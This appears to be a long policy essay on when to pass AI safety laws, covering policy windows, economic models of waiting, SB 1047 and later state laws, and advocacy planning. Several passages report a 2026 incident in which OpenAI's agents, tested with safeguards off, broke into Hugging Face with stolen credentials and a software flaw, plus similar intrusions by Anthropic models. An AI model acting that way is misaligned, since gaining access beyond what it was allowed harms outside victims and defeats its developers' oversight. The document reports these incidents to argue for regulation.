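
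An obvious objection to giving a government new regulatory tools is that it will look for excuses to use them. Proponents reply that elected officials can supervise the agencies, and that most of the tools only gather information. They also argue that if private organisations handled oversight, somebody in government would still have to license them and check their work.

The argument for unlimited spending is less convincing. Winter and Bullock say that, given the stakes, a measure with a 95% chance of achieving nothing would still be worth its price. That may be true of money, which a rich government can borrow, but not of political capital, because a senator who spends a year on a whistleblower bill has less time and fewer favours left for anything else.

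Their plan also depends on a later legislature being willing to act. Writing in April 2026, they expected that a strong response might become "politically inevitable" if serious dangers appeared. The Hugging Face breach came three months later, and Congress passed no frontier safety law that autumn. The breach may not have been serious enough to test the prediction. Even so, well-informed officials can't do much with their options unless Congress gives them the power to act.

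### Passing binding rules while the window is open

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. He was writing seven weeks after the company accepted responsibility for the breach. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, incident reporting and agreed standards for when development should slow or stop. He wrote that no first step would be perfect, but that the greater risk was "waiting too long to take one."

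Lehane wanted the states to keep passing laws until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, companion chatbots and the screening of gene-synthesis orders. OpenAI hadn't endorsed some of them before, and Lehane said it had changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in the rules Lehane proposes. Its agents had just attacked another company, so it had good reason to look responsible. Lehane writes that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, so safeguards help OpenAI sell its products. The company had also already introduced some of the monitoring it wanted rivals to adopt. But Lehane would apply the frontier rules only to a handful of the richest developers and exempt startups, which weakens the usual complaint that big companies want rules to crush small ones. He did not commit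 OpenAI to any particular federal bill, and the bills it supports when Congress votes will be better evidence of its intentions.

The California report is a more disinterested source. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have put safety duties on developers of very expensive models. Bommasani and colleagues take no position on any particular bill, so they belong only partly in this camp. But they warn that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely", and they argue that evidence can include more than harm that has already happened, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would do terrible damage without watching one explode.

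An international scientific report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt useless measures if they act on thin evidence, but may be unprepared or too late if they wait for strong evidence. Drawing on that report, Bommasani and colleagues propose passing laws that produce evidence, such as requirements to disclose safety practices and report harmful incidents.

Winter and Bullock recommend many of the same measures but describe them as preparation, even though a law requiring companies to report is a binding rule. The two camps disagree about whether to go further now and set a safety level that companies must meet.

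Both draw lessons from the early internet, but opposite ones. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise security. Researchers were warning about insecure systems by 1976, the Morris worm confirmed the danger twelve years later, and by 2002 the flaws were so widespread that it was too late to secure the internet's foundations. Winter and Bullock think the American government's hands-off approach to the internet has worked well. Both may be right, since the openness that let the industry grow also let the security flaws spread.

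The security lesson is also harder to apply to AI than it looks, because the early internet was a government project. Officials could have asked their own engineers for a safer design, but today they would have to impose one on private companies. Bommasani and colleagues' damage figures also need care, because they put the cost to the United States at millions of dollars a year but cite consumer losses of 0.9–4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

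### Restricting frontier development now

The best-known demand for immediate restriction is the open letter of March 2023, which *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) quotes at length. Its signatories wanted AI laboratories to pause for six months, and governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write safety protocols that made systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories said they wanted to stop only a race to build ever larger and less predictable models, not AI development in general.

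This would reverse Thierer's burden of proof by requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they build it. Part of the case for doing it immediately is Barnett's argument that governments may later lose the ability to do so.

Winter and Bullock object that every revolutionary technology is risky, so a strict demand for proof of safety would have blocked every one. They also argue that if democracies stopped, authoritarian states would almost certainly continue. Finally, they note that powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so its possible benefits could be as vast as its possible harms.

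The point about authoritarian states is strong against an American pause and weaker against an agreement that other countries could verify, but no such agreement exists. The point about benefits leaves out that a ten-year pause would postpone most of them, while extinction would end them for good. Delay would be as bad as extinction only if another catastrophe that AI would have prevented happened during those ten years.

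The gap between this camp and the others has narrowed since 2023. Lehane and Amodei both say development may have to slow or stop. But they would let AI companies continue until a system failed a safety standard, whereas the letter's proposal would have made companies stop first.

### What waiting is worth

Economists would say that waiting is valuable when a decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming. This is difficult to apply to AI policy because both the harm and the rule may be hard to reverse.

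Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule costs society 10 a year. If the technology is dangerous, it does 40 of damage a year without the rule and none with it. The government thinks there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous and will find out after one year. The table gives the expected cost over two years. Damage marked "permanent" continues in the second year whatever the government does.

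| Situation | Act now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Government can repeal the rule; a later rule stops the damage | 12 | 10 |
| Government can repeal the rule; damage is permanent | 12 | 16 |
| Government can't repeal the rule; a later rule stops the damage | 20 | 10 |
| Government can't repeal the rule; damage is permanent | 20 | 16 |

If the damage and the rule are both reversible, waiting leads to slightly smaller losses. If only the damage is permanent, acting now is better. If both are permanent, waiting is better again, but that depends on the size of the damage. If the damage were 60 a year instead of 40, waiting would lead to a loss of 24 in the last row, and the government should act even though it could never repeal the rule.

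Economists have studied this conflict for decades in environmental policy, where a power company that has installed filters can't get its money back. Sims notes in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible environmental damage. That favours waiting, but it doesn't transfer neatly to AI, because a reporting duty has few sunk costs and human extinction is much less reversible than most pollution. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) concludes from a climate exercise that waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the danger develops slowly, while slow learning and a fast-moving danger favour early action.

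### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, but nobody knows at first whether it will. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The damage is proportional to how good the technology has become, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

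Society learns by waiting. If *μ* is the believed probability that a disaster will eventually happen, and *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, then every year without one lowers *μ*:

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

A sector should switch once its extra output today exceeds its expected loss:

*αN* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

Here *N* and *O* are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are their growth rates, and *α* measures how well the new technology suits the sector. *η* is the chance that the sector can't switch back, *δ* is the size of the damage, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future.

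Acemoglu and Lensman find that society should gradually adopt a technology that might cause a disaster, starting where it would do the least harm and speeding up as people become more confident. In their example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The damage is one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that adopt the technology can't go back. Full adoption then takes about 40 years. People learn about the risk very slowly, since ten years without a disaster lower its estimated chance only from 20% to about 13%.

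Full adoption takes longer, almost 60 years, if the technology improves faster. This happens because the formula divides future damage by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 4% a year, raising growth from 2.6% to 3.8% shrinks that gap from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2, so the same damage weighs seven times as much. Delaying adoption also loses little, because the benefits lie so far in the future. The result depends on growth being close to the discount rate and damage exceeding the technology's output. When the damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption.

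Acemoglu and Lensman's model supports legislating early, since they want society to wait before *using* the technology. Companies don't bear all the damage they cause, so they adopt it too fast, and the government has to restrain them from the start by taxing its use or temporarily keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors. The government can relax these rules as years pass without a disaster. This is close to the opposite of Thierer's approach. But the model covers the use of AI across the economy, not a pause on training new AI systems, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to interpret it with caution.

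Joshua Gans disputes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people discover the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. He thinks many harms appear only in use. A simple version of his model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes any danger more likely to show up before the second. Suppose the damage is three times the benefit and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. A planner who ignored learning would reject the technology if the chance of harm were above 33%. A planner who wanted to learn, and could withdraw the technology later, should adopt it fully at any chance up to 49%. (The 49% figure follows from Gans's payoffs. The threshold printed in his January 2024 draft would give 90%, but it appears to contain a sign error.) If the planner could not withdraw the technology, full adoption would make sense only up to about 21%.

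Gans's model provides the best economic argument for Thierer's side, but the argument applies only to AI uses that people can withdraw. A school can stop using a bad tutoring program, but nobody can recall a dangerous AI model once its weights are public.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. They find that the safest policy for a regulator who doesn't know what a company knows or wants is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company can scale up in each period that the regulator changes as information arrives. They also prove that, among policies with the same worst-case guarantee, this is the only one the regulator never has a reason to abandon midway. The proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same, so it doesn't cover cases where an election changes them. It also assumes that the regulator can measure scale and enforce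 the cap, which requires the capacity Winter and Bullock want governments to build.

### The costs of acting early

In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, policy researcher Anton Leicht (2024) argues that safety advocates tried to do too much with the attention that followed ChatGPT. Leicht describes a "boy-who-cried-wolf" effect, in which politicians remember advocates' frightening scenarios but forget the hedges that usually accompany them. Some politicians became convinced that AI would soon help people make biological weapons. Advocates lost credibility when studies then suggested that the models available at the time added little to that risk.

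The biological warnings look better supported now than when Leicht wrote in December 2024. Six months later, Bommasani and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. This doesn't prove that anybody has used a model to make a weapon, but it suggests that the advocates were wrong about the date more than about the danger. An official who was told to expect trouble in 2023 may not care about the difference. Advocates can protect their credibility by saying which test results would worry or reassure them instead of predicting a year. They can't do much about the fact that a warning will still look like a false alarm if it leads to effective precautions.

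Early laws can also target the wrong technology. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, with which Congress tried to settle a fight over home copying of digital music. The act required manufacturers of digital audio recorders to build in copy controls and pay royalties. It became mostly obsolete almost immediately because people started copying music on personal computers, which it didn't cover. SB 1047 might have had a similar problem. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind R1.

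SB 1047 would still have covered anyone who spent that much, so the DeepSeek release arguably made it incomplete rather than useless. A better answer is to let an agency update the threshold, as Winter and Bullock recommend and as an earlier version of the bill would have done. They think legislators probably added the fixed figure to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them, so the flexible version may have been harder to pass.

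Leicht's second worry is organised opposition. A law against future dangers imposes burdens straight away but brings few visible benefits for years. During the fight over SB 1047, the bill's opponents got to know one another and learned which arguments work. He would have used the first political window to build and protect AI safety institutes, which faced far less opposition.

Later events only partly support Leicht's argument. California passed a narrower law, SB 53, the year after Newsom's veto, and OpenAI has since endorsed bills it once held back from endorsing. This looks rather like Kingdon's softening. But the opposition Leicht feared may be one reason SB 53 was weaker, though industry would have organised sooner or later whatever the advocates did. Leicht also admits that his argument is less persuasive if AI becomes dangerous in sudden jumps, without smaller disasters to warn people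 first.

The last danger is that a weak law uses up the political opportunity for a stronger one. In 1966 American cigarette packets began to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that tobacco companies had lobbied for that line in place of a stronger warning. South Dakota legislators had considered requiring a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rules then overrode stricter state efforts, and Congress didn't require specific warnings, including one about lung cancer, until 1984.

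Lehane would say that a legislature can improve an imperfect law later. The EU's AI Act and the cigarette warnings suggest that this is possible but can be slow. The harm from a weak federal law depends largely on whether it preempts, or overrides, state law. If it lets states go further, advocates lose some momentum. If it preempts state law, it also removes the places where a stronger law could have started. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws for this reason. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill in 2025.

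### The facts that divide the positions

Much of this dispute is about facts, but people who agree on them could still disagree about how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI.

Whether to legislate early depends partly on how easily governments can undo a rule. Winter and Bullock say regulation is stickier than people expect, and Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so it would struggle to correct a mistake. But if laws are that hard to pass, a government that waits may also fail to get one when it needs it. Some kinds of rules are easier to undo than others. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI within days of taking office, while a threshold written into a statute can outlast its usefulness by years. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule may also start defending it because it burdens their competitors.

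If governments could build capacity quickly, waiting would be much safer than Winter and Bullock think. They say it takes years, but they don't measure it. By December 2024, thirteen months after Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, Leicht thought such institutes had already proved "remarkably effective" at building expertise. So a government may be able to assemble a good testing team in about a year if it pays well enough. Winter and Bullock say the British institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as the American one. Legal powers take longer. Four years passed between the Solarium Commission's report and the first proposed rules on cyber incidents.

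The hardest question is whether clear evidence would arrive in time. It often did in the history that Bommasani and colleagues review. Studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and a 1968 report for the American oil industry linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps. The companies hid or disputed what they knew, and governments were slow to act. If AI follows that pattern, disclosure rules would help more than waiting for better science, because AI companies probably know more about their models than anyone else.

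AI might not follow the tobacco precedent. Cigarettes killed people for decades but did not become more dangerous each year, so a late law could still save millions of lives. People who favor immediate restrictions on frontier AI development fear that the first unmistakable evidence will be an irreversible disaster. Neither side can prove this or rule it out in advance. If the July breach did not persuade those who want to wait, they should say now what evidence would, so that others can hold them to it later.

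## What advocates can prepare, and what they do in the first days

Whether advocates want a strong law or a weak one in its place, they have to guess which problem will reach officials first, draft a text, cut it to a page and show it to legislative staff. They also need supporters whom those staff respect, and they need to agree with their allies on what they would settle for.

### Choosing a problem and drafting the text

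The first guess matters because a bill written for one crisis may be useless in another. Suppose somebody releases an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Small hospitals and town councils with no security staff would suffer early, and many voters would demand a ban on open models. A bill about how AI companies contain their own tests would seem irrelevant, although it would have suited the Hugging Face breach.

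*the scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay from September 2026, suggests a way to decide what to prepare first. It imagines a president calling AI executives and security advisers to an emergency meeting about superintelligence, and predicts that the following weeks would resemble the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis more than a treaty negotiation. The essay estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying limits on frontier AI, and that an emergency could multiply that number by a hundred or a thousand. Elaborate work, such as cryptographic proof of what a company has trained, can therefore wait for the extra staff. Inspection procedures and a count of who owns which chips need to be ready beforehand, because the people at the meeting will have to use whatever exists. The multiplier is only a guess, but this order makes sense even if the real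 number is much lower.

When the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an American advocacy group, wrote model legislation (a complete bill that a legislator could introduce), congressional staff kept asking which Cabinet department would run the proposed new office. To answer them, CAIP had to study the organisation charts of the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. It also spoke to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which looked like a natural home for the office, and learned that the institute doesn't regulate anybody and didn't want to become a regulator. CAIP decided that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024. CAIP probably wouldn't have learned of the institute's reluctance from the academic literature, since few scholars write about such things.

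This kind of problem is hard to see in a vague proposal. For example, "The government could require owners of advanced chips to register them" leaves every hard choice to somebody else. In CAIP's more specific version, the Department of Energy would hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every A100 and H100, two of Nvidia's AI chips. A critic can object that three people are too few or that Energy is the wrong department, and the drafter can fix it. Three pages can be enough for a useful bill, and the text needn't be polished because Congress has its own lawyers to correct the form.

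Even CAIP, which favoured making frontier developers carry insurance, never worked out the minimum cover, the largest deductible or who would pay if one huge claim bankrupted the insurer. It listed insurance among eleven ideas that nobody had turned into finished documents, and it estimated that the field had at least three researchers for every advocate. There should be far more ideas than drafts, because many proposals look worse on closer inspection. But having an idea takes an afternoon and drafting it may take months, so a field that spends most of its time on ideas will still end up short of drafts.

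Drafters also have to choose criteria a regulator can check. Common Dreams' *Congress Should Regulate What AI Agents Can Do*, an opinion article, responds to Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's plan to ban systems that surpass human abilities. Companies could argue for years about whether a model had crossed that line. Regulators could more easily check whether an agent can run code, spend money or reach a protected database, so the article proposes stricter duties for agents with more of these powers. But in the breach, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw to get access that nobody had given them, so a law based on permissions would also have to cover access an agent could gain without permission.

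### Staff, supporters and allies

Few legislators will read even three pages. gabsherm recommends that advocates write a proposal short enough to anchor a negotiation and sound enough to survive scrutiny, and circulate it early so that staff think of it when the problem becomes urgent. Members of Congress often take their cues from staff before listening to outside experts. For the incident-reporting bill, advocates could use the page to specify who must report what, to which agency, by when and at what cost. They should also answer the objection opponents will raise first.

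The new AI caucus in the House gives outsiders a good way to reach lawmakers. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans. Its members want to build relationships with outside experts, and after an incident they'll probably call people they already know.

Support is most useful when it comes from somebody a sceptical legislator didn't expect. Lau and colleagues note that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a roadmap that included mandatory incident reporting, liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A Republican can cite that more comfortably than a letter from progressive campaigners. Insiders may have even more influence, as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic did with the Senate negotiators.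 Advocates can prepare by finding lawyers for worried employees and telling those employees which congressional staff to call.

Allies often want the same measure for different reasons. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommend an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. They think it fits when the deeper dispute won't end soon and the practical problem can't wait. For example, someone worried about biased algorithms and someone worried about human extinction could both support limits on military AI. Stix and Maas point to the scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, who kept to a few concrete goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, fell into a public quarrel in 2003 and missed a chance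 to involve politicians in responsible development.

Stix and Maas acknowledge three drawbacks. The agreement may collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may also cut short a discussion that would have produced a better policy. Worst of all, the allies could agree only on a phrase like "responsible AI development", which is too vague to guide action.

Members of Congress came close to this in September 2026, when ten representatives, including the sponsors of the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills but didn't choose one, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled that Thursday's votes without having to refuse a particular bill, and the House left for its pre-election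 recess a day early.

Preemption is the most important thing for a coalition to settle privately, because industry will want it in return for almost any federal duty. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a December panel that shows where allies could split. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said Congress should match the strongest state protections, and thought a strong enough federal law could serve as a common standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, wanted states to keep authority over matters such as children's safety and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks. He criticised a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler and Fiefia could easily sign the same letter about AI safety and then disagree about a real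 bill, so it is better to discover such disagreements before a committee chair wants an answer the same day.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's SB 1047 is an example of what can happen to a draft after it fails. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for yearly independent audits. They couldn't have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that a law based on a model's size and cost could give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous.

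By the summer of 2026, three states had laws that contained recognisable parts of it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) lists them in order: Wiener's SB 53 in California, Assemblymember Alex Bores's RAISE Act in New York, and Representative Daniel Didech's SB 315 in Illinois. KTVU says Bores built on SB 53, but the influence was less direct. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, and that version still resembled SB 1047 and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to SB 53.

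| Part of SB 1047 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| A written safety protocol | SB 53 and the RAISE Act make large developers publish one |
| Incident reports to the state within 72 hours | New York kept the 72 hours; SB 53 usually allows 15 days |
| Protection for whistleblowers, and plans for a public computing cluster | SB 53 kept both |
| Independent audits | SB 53 left them out; Illinois required them in SB 315, starting in 2028 |
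| A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act contains it |
| The ability to shut a model down | SB 53 left it out; members of Congress proposed it in July 2026 |
| The $100 million training-cost threshold | SB 53 kept 10²⁶ operations but puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |

Most of the provisions that survived in California and New York require companies to disclose information. The provisions that were dropped would have forced a company to hold back a model or switch it off.

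SB 53 still depends on size, which Newsom had objected to in his veto message, but he signed it exactly a year after the veto. It required less than the vetoed bill and had more support. The experts he had commissioned recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The leading developers had already published safety frameworks, so a requirement to publish one would add little work, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. The revenue threshold reassured startups. The US Senate had also just refused to block state AI laws, which made it harder to argue that California should leave regulation to the federal government.

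SB 53's narrower text has a drawback that became clear in 2026. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it might not have counted, though another part of the definition covers some models that deceive their developers. SB 1047 had included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its agents had broken in, so a shorter reporting deadline wouldn't have helped, but a duty to monitor agents during tests might have. Advocates should check old drafts against each new incident in this way.

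Other legislators have reused provisions from SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah, which combined the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million with safety plans, whistleblower protection and incident reports within 15 days. The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but went no further after the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to reintroduce the bill. The federal Frontier Act uses the same 10²⁶ threshold, but a clause in the House bill would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The act could therefore displace state laws that, like it, derive from SB 1047, unless Trahan's November revision, which spares stricter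 state laws, prevails.

This history doesn't prove that the draft itself caused the outcome. Wiener wrote both California bills, and a determined sponsor who keeps his seat may matter more than any particular text. But the legislators who followed him didn't have to write the definitions and thresholds from scratch.

### The February 2020 checklist

In February 2020 many specialists could see a pandemic coming, while most politicians were still busy with other things. A memo written for an event in early 2026 recommends that AI organisations prepare for a similar month, in which AI suddenly becomes the most important issue in politics. Its author had asked people who expected very rapid AI progress what they would do when that month came, and they mostly said they would fly to Washington and talk to everyone they knew.

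The memo recommends a runbook, a list of specific tasks for the one to three most likely crises. Each organisation should update its list twice a year and be ready to start on it immediately. The memo acknowledges that most people will guess the wrong crisis, but argues that an imperfect plan is better than none. Writing the list is useful even if no crisis occurs, because it reveals gaps that an organisation can fix now. For example, staff who list "call the committee's staff director" may realise that nobody in the office has met the director, and can arrange an introduction that month.

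A related proposal divides the plan into the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month. The group decides in advance who will explain the event to the public, who will brief officials, which outside experts will speak and which foreign contacts to call. It also decides what to ask for and which bad ideas to rebut. Here is a hypothetical plan for a ten-person group with an incident-reporting bill.

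| Period | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Director | Decides whether the event fits the plan; calls the bill's sponsors and committee staff |
| | Technical lead | Writes one page that separates established facts from guesses |
| | Press officer | Offers reporters two experts who agreed months ago to speak |
| First week | Drafter | Tests the bill's definitions against the event and sends out a corrected text |
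| | Coalition manager | Gets allies to agree on one request |
| | Policy lead | Rebuts the likeliest harmful proposals; calls foreign contacts |
| First month | Everybody | Find witnesses for hearings and a bill that must pass; set a date for returning to ordinary work |

The director's decision is the hardest. For the first five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that an AI company was responsible. A group that published an explanation within the first 72 hours would have misdescribed what happened.

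### One firm's failure or a general problem

Advocates of the 72-hour plan say speed matters because leading news outlets largely settle within 48 to 72 hours whether people see an event as one company's mistake or as a problem with AI development in general. They attribute this claim to the communications scholars Robert Entman and Shanto Iyengar, but neither scholar's best-known work supports the figure.

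Iyengar's 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?* reports experiments in which some viewers watched episodic television news reports, about a particular person or event, and others watched thematic reports, about wider conditions. The episodic reports generally made viewers more likely to hold individuals responsible and less likely to blame society or government, though the effect varied by issue. The experiments did not measure how soon an interpretation becomes fixed. Entman compared American coverage of the Soviet Union shooting down a Korean airliner in 1983 with coverage of the United States shooting down an Iranian one in 1988. Journalists presented the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure. This is good evidence that framing matters, but it doesn't establish a three-day deadline.

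Some research suggests otherwise. H. Iris Chyi and Maxwell McCombs followed the *New York Times* for a month after the 1999 Columbine school shooting and found that the paper kept reframing the story, paying more attention to American society as a whole as time passed. The 48-to-72-hour claim is therefore unsupported. Speaking early may still help, if only because reporters need people to quote.

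The July breach didn't follow a three-day timetable either. On 30 July, two weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure, Branch (2026) was still arguing in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the breach was more than an isolated technical failure. Anthropic reported its own models' intrusions the same day, which made it much harder to argue that the problem was one careless company. By mid-September the ten representatives were writing about incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta together. An advocate who wants people to see a general problem should therefore look for a second case, for instance by asking every other developer whether the same thing has happened there.

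Branch also blamed OpenAI for choosing to run the test with its safeguards off. Blaming the company gives readers somebody to hold responsible, and it is consistent with the broader argument because the complaint that no law constrained OpenAI's choice applies equally to its competitors.

### How prepared groups fared after the July breach

The evidence is thin and mostly shows how quickly lawmakers acted. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled their AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). It isn't clear whether they had a draft before the breach. Lieu's press release also cited the government's earlier use of export controls to restrain two Anthropic models, so the idea may be older than the incident.

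FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* shows two other members of Congress doing what Kingdon would predict. Jay Obernolte said the breach showed why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needed more resources, and Lori Trahan used Anthropic's disclosure to demand progress on the Frontier Act. Ten days after OpenAI's admission, dozens of organisations and academics, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sent Congress a letter asking it to investigate, a concrete request that groups with very different worries could share. Republican senator Josh Hawley began an investigation in September, though nothing shows that the letter influenced him, and most of the organisations were on the left.

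Wiener, Bores and Didech already knew the subject and had legislative records. On 4 September they jointly called on AI companies to negotiate a framework for pacing development, with independent verification. They said the framework was not a substitute for laws, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing eight days later. The timing at most suggests that their call influenced him, because the idea had been circulating for years.

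The Senate talks show that apparent progress can fade within weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill as early as the following week. Nineteen days later, the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session.

Some people told the February 2020 checklist's author that planning inspired by it had been very helpful after the breach. This is encouraging, but the reports come from satisfied users, and nobody has compared those users with groups that had no plan.

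### What can go wrong

A group that activates its plan for the wrong event makes its own and its allies' later warnings less credible. The memo acknowledges this but predicts that social pressure will make most people act too late rather than too early. The reaction to the biological warnings of 2023 suggests that both mistakes happen. A group could reduce the risk by writing down beforehand what would activate the plan, such as harm to outsiders that the victim or an independent investigator has confirmed.

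Using a tragedy to pass an unrelated bill is wrong, and it can backfire when somebody asks what the bill would have changed. Advocates should be able to answer that question before they mention the victims. If the answer is "nothing", they can still argue that the event reveals a wider danger, but they should say that the bill wouldn't have prevented this harm. They should speak to victims' families before using their stories. They must never provoke an incident to make their point, a rule stated explicitly in writing on how to prepare for warning shots.

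A frightened legislature may also pass a popular but harmful measure. After a wave of AI-assisted hacking, it might ban open models and consider the problem solved, although the most advanced systems belong to companies that keep their weights private. Some advocates fear strict limits on deployment that leave training untouched, because companies could keep building more capable systems while the public saw less of what AI could do. Others reply that such limits would also slow training by reducing revenue and therefore investment. The answer depends on how the limits apply to internal use and how much companies rely on sales. A coalition should work out its position before anyone publicly proposes such limits.

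Industry will usually have more lobbyists than safety advocates do. gabsherm's post puts the number of registered federal AI lobbyists at 3,500, more than six for every member of Congress, but gives no source. Some of them may work for hospitals or universities that merely use AI, so the number probably overstates the opposition to safety rules. But companies can also afford to keep talking to the same officials for years, including between crises. gabsherm adds that several bodies that once brought outside expertise into government have closed or become inactive, including a federal board that reviewed major cyber incidents. Safety advocates can't match industry's spending, but they can recruit companies that would benefit from a rule. They can also narrow a bill until its richest opponents lose interest, as happened between SB 1047 and SB 53, though this works partly by giving up what those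 opponents disliked.

The window may also never open, or may open for a different problem. A draft can still be useful in ordinary politics, since SB 53 became law without any AI disaster. Drafting takes fairly little work, so an unused draft would waste less effort than a staff that spends years rehearsing for one imagined crisis and neglects bills it could pass now.

### When governments are uninterested

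Most of the time there is no crisis, and officials have other priorities. Jess Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* after the 2025 Paris summit, where the US vice president said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone sees three things that advocates can do in such periods.

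Advocates can try to raise interest by making better arguments to officials or the public. This assumes that important people would care more if they knew more, which Whittlestone thinks is reasonable only up to a point. An official who fully understands the danger may still fear slow growth more.

Advocates can also accept the current level of interest and look for measures that serve another goal the government already has. Whittlestone gives three examples. AI-assisted vaccine development appeals to a government that wants innovation and would help against an engineered virus. A public institute that tests models can spot commercial trends as well as dangers, and it interests security officials. Preparing for AI-enabled attacks on power or water systems makes sense even to people who dismiss talk of extinction. Whittlestone insists that the other benefit must be real. A safety group that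 falsely presents its bill as an economic measure may win a vote, but the officials it misled will trust it less afterwards.

The third path is to write blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing today and keep them ready. Whittlestone would ideally pursue all three paths together, but that is too much for one organisation, so groups would have to divide the work. Blueprints are the easiest to neglect because no official is asking for them and a funder sees no result for years. In 2025 a funder might reasonably have preferred the vaccine project to another bill on frontier models, and by September 2026 Congress had enough bills but lacked agreement. A group starting now could do more good by finding out which existing draft Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar might all accept than by writing a new one.

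## What governments can build before they need it

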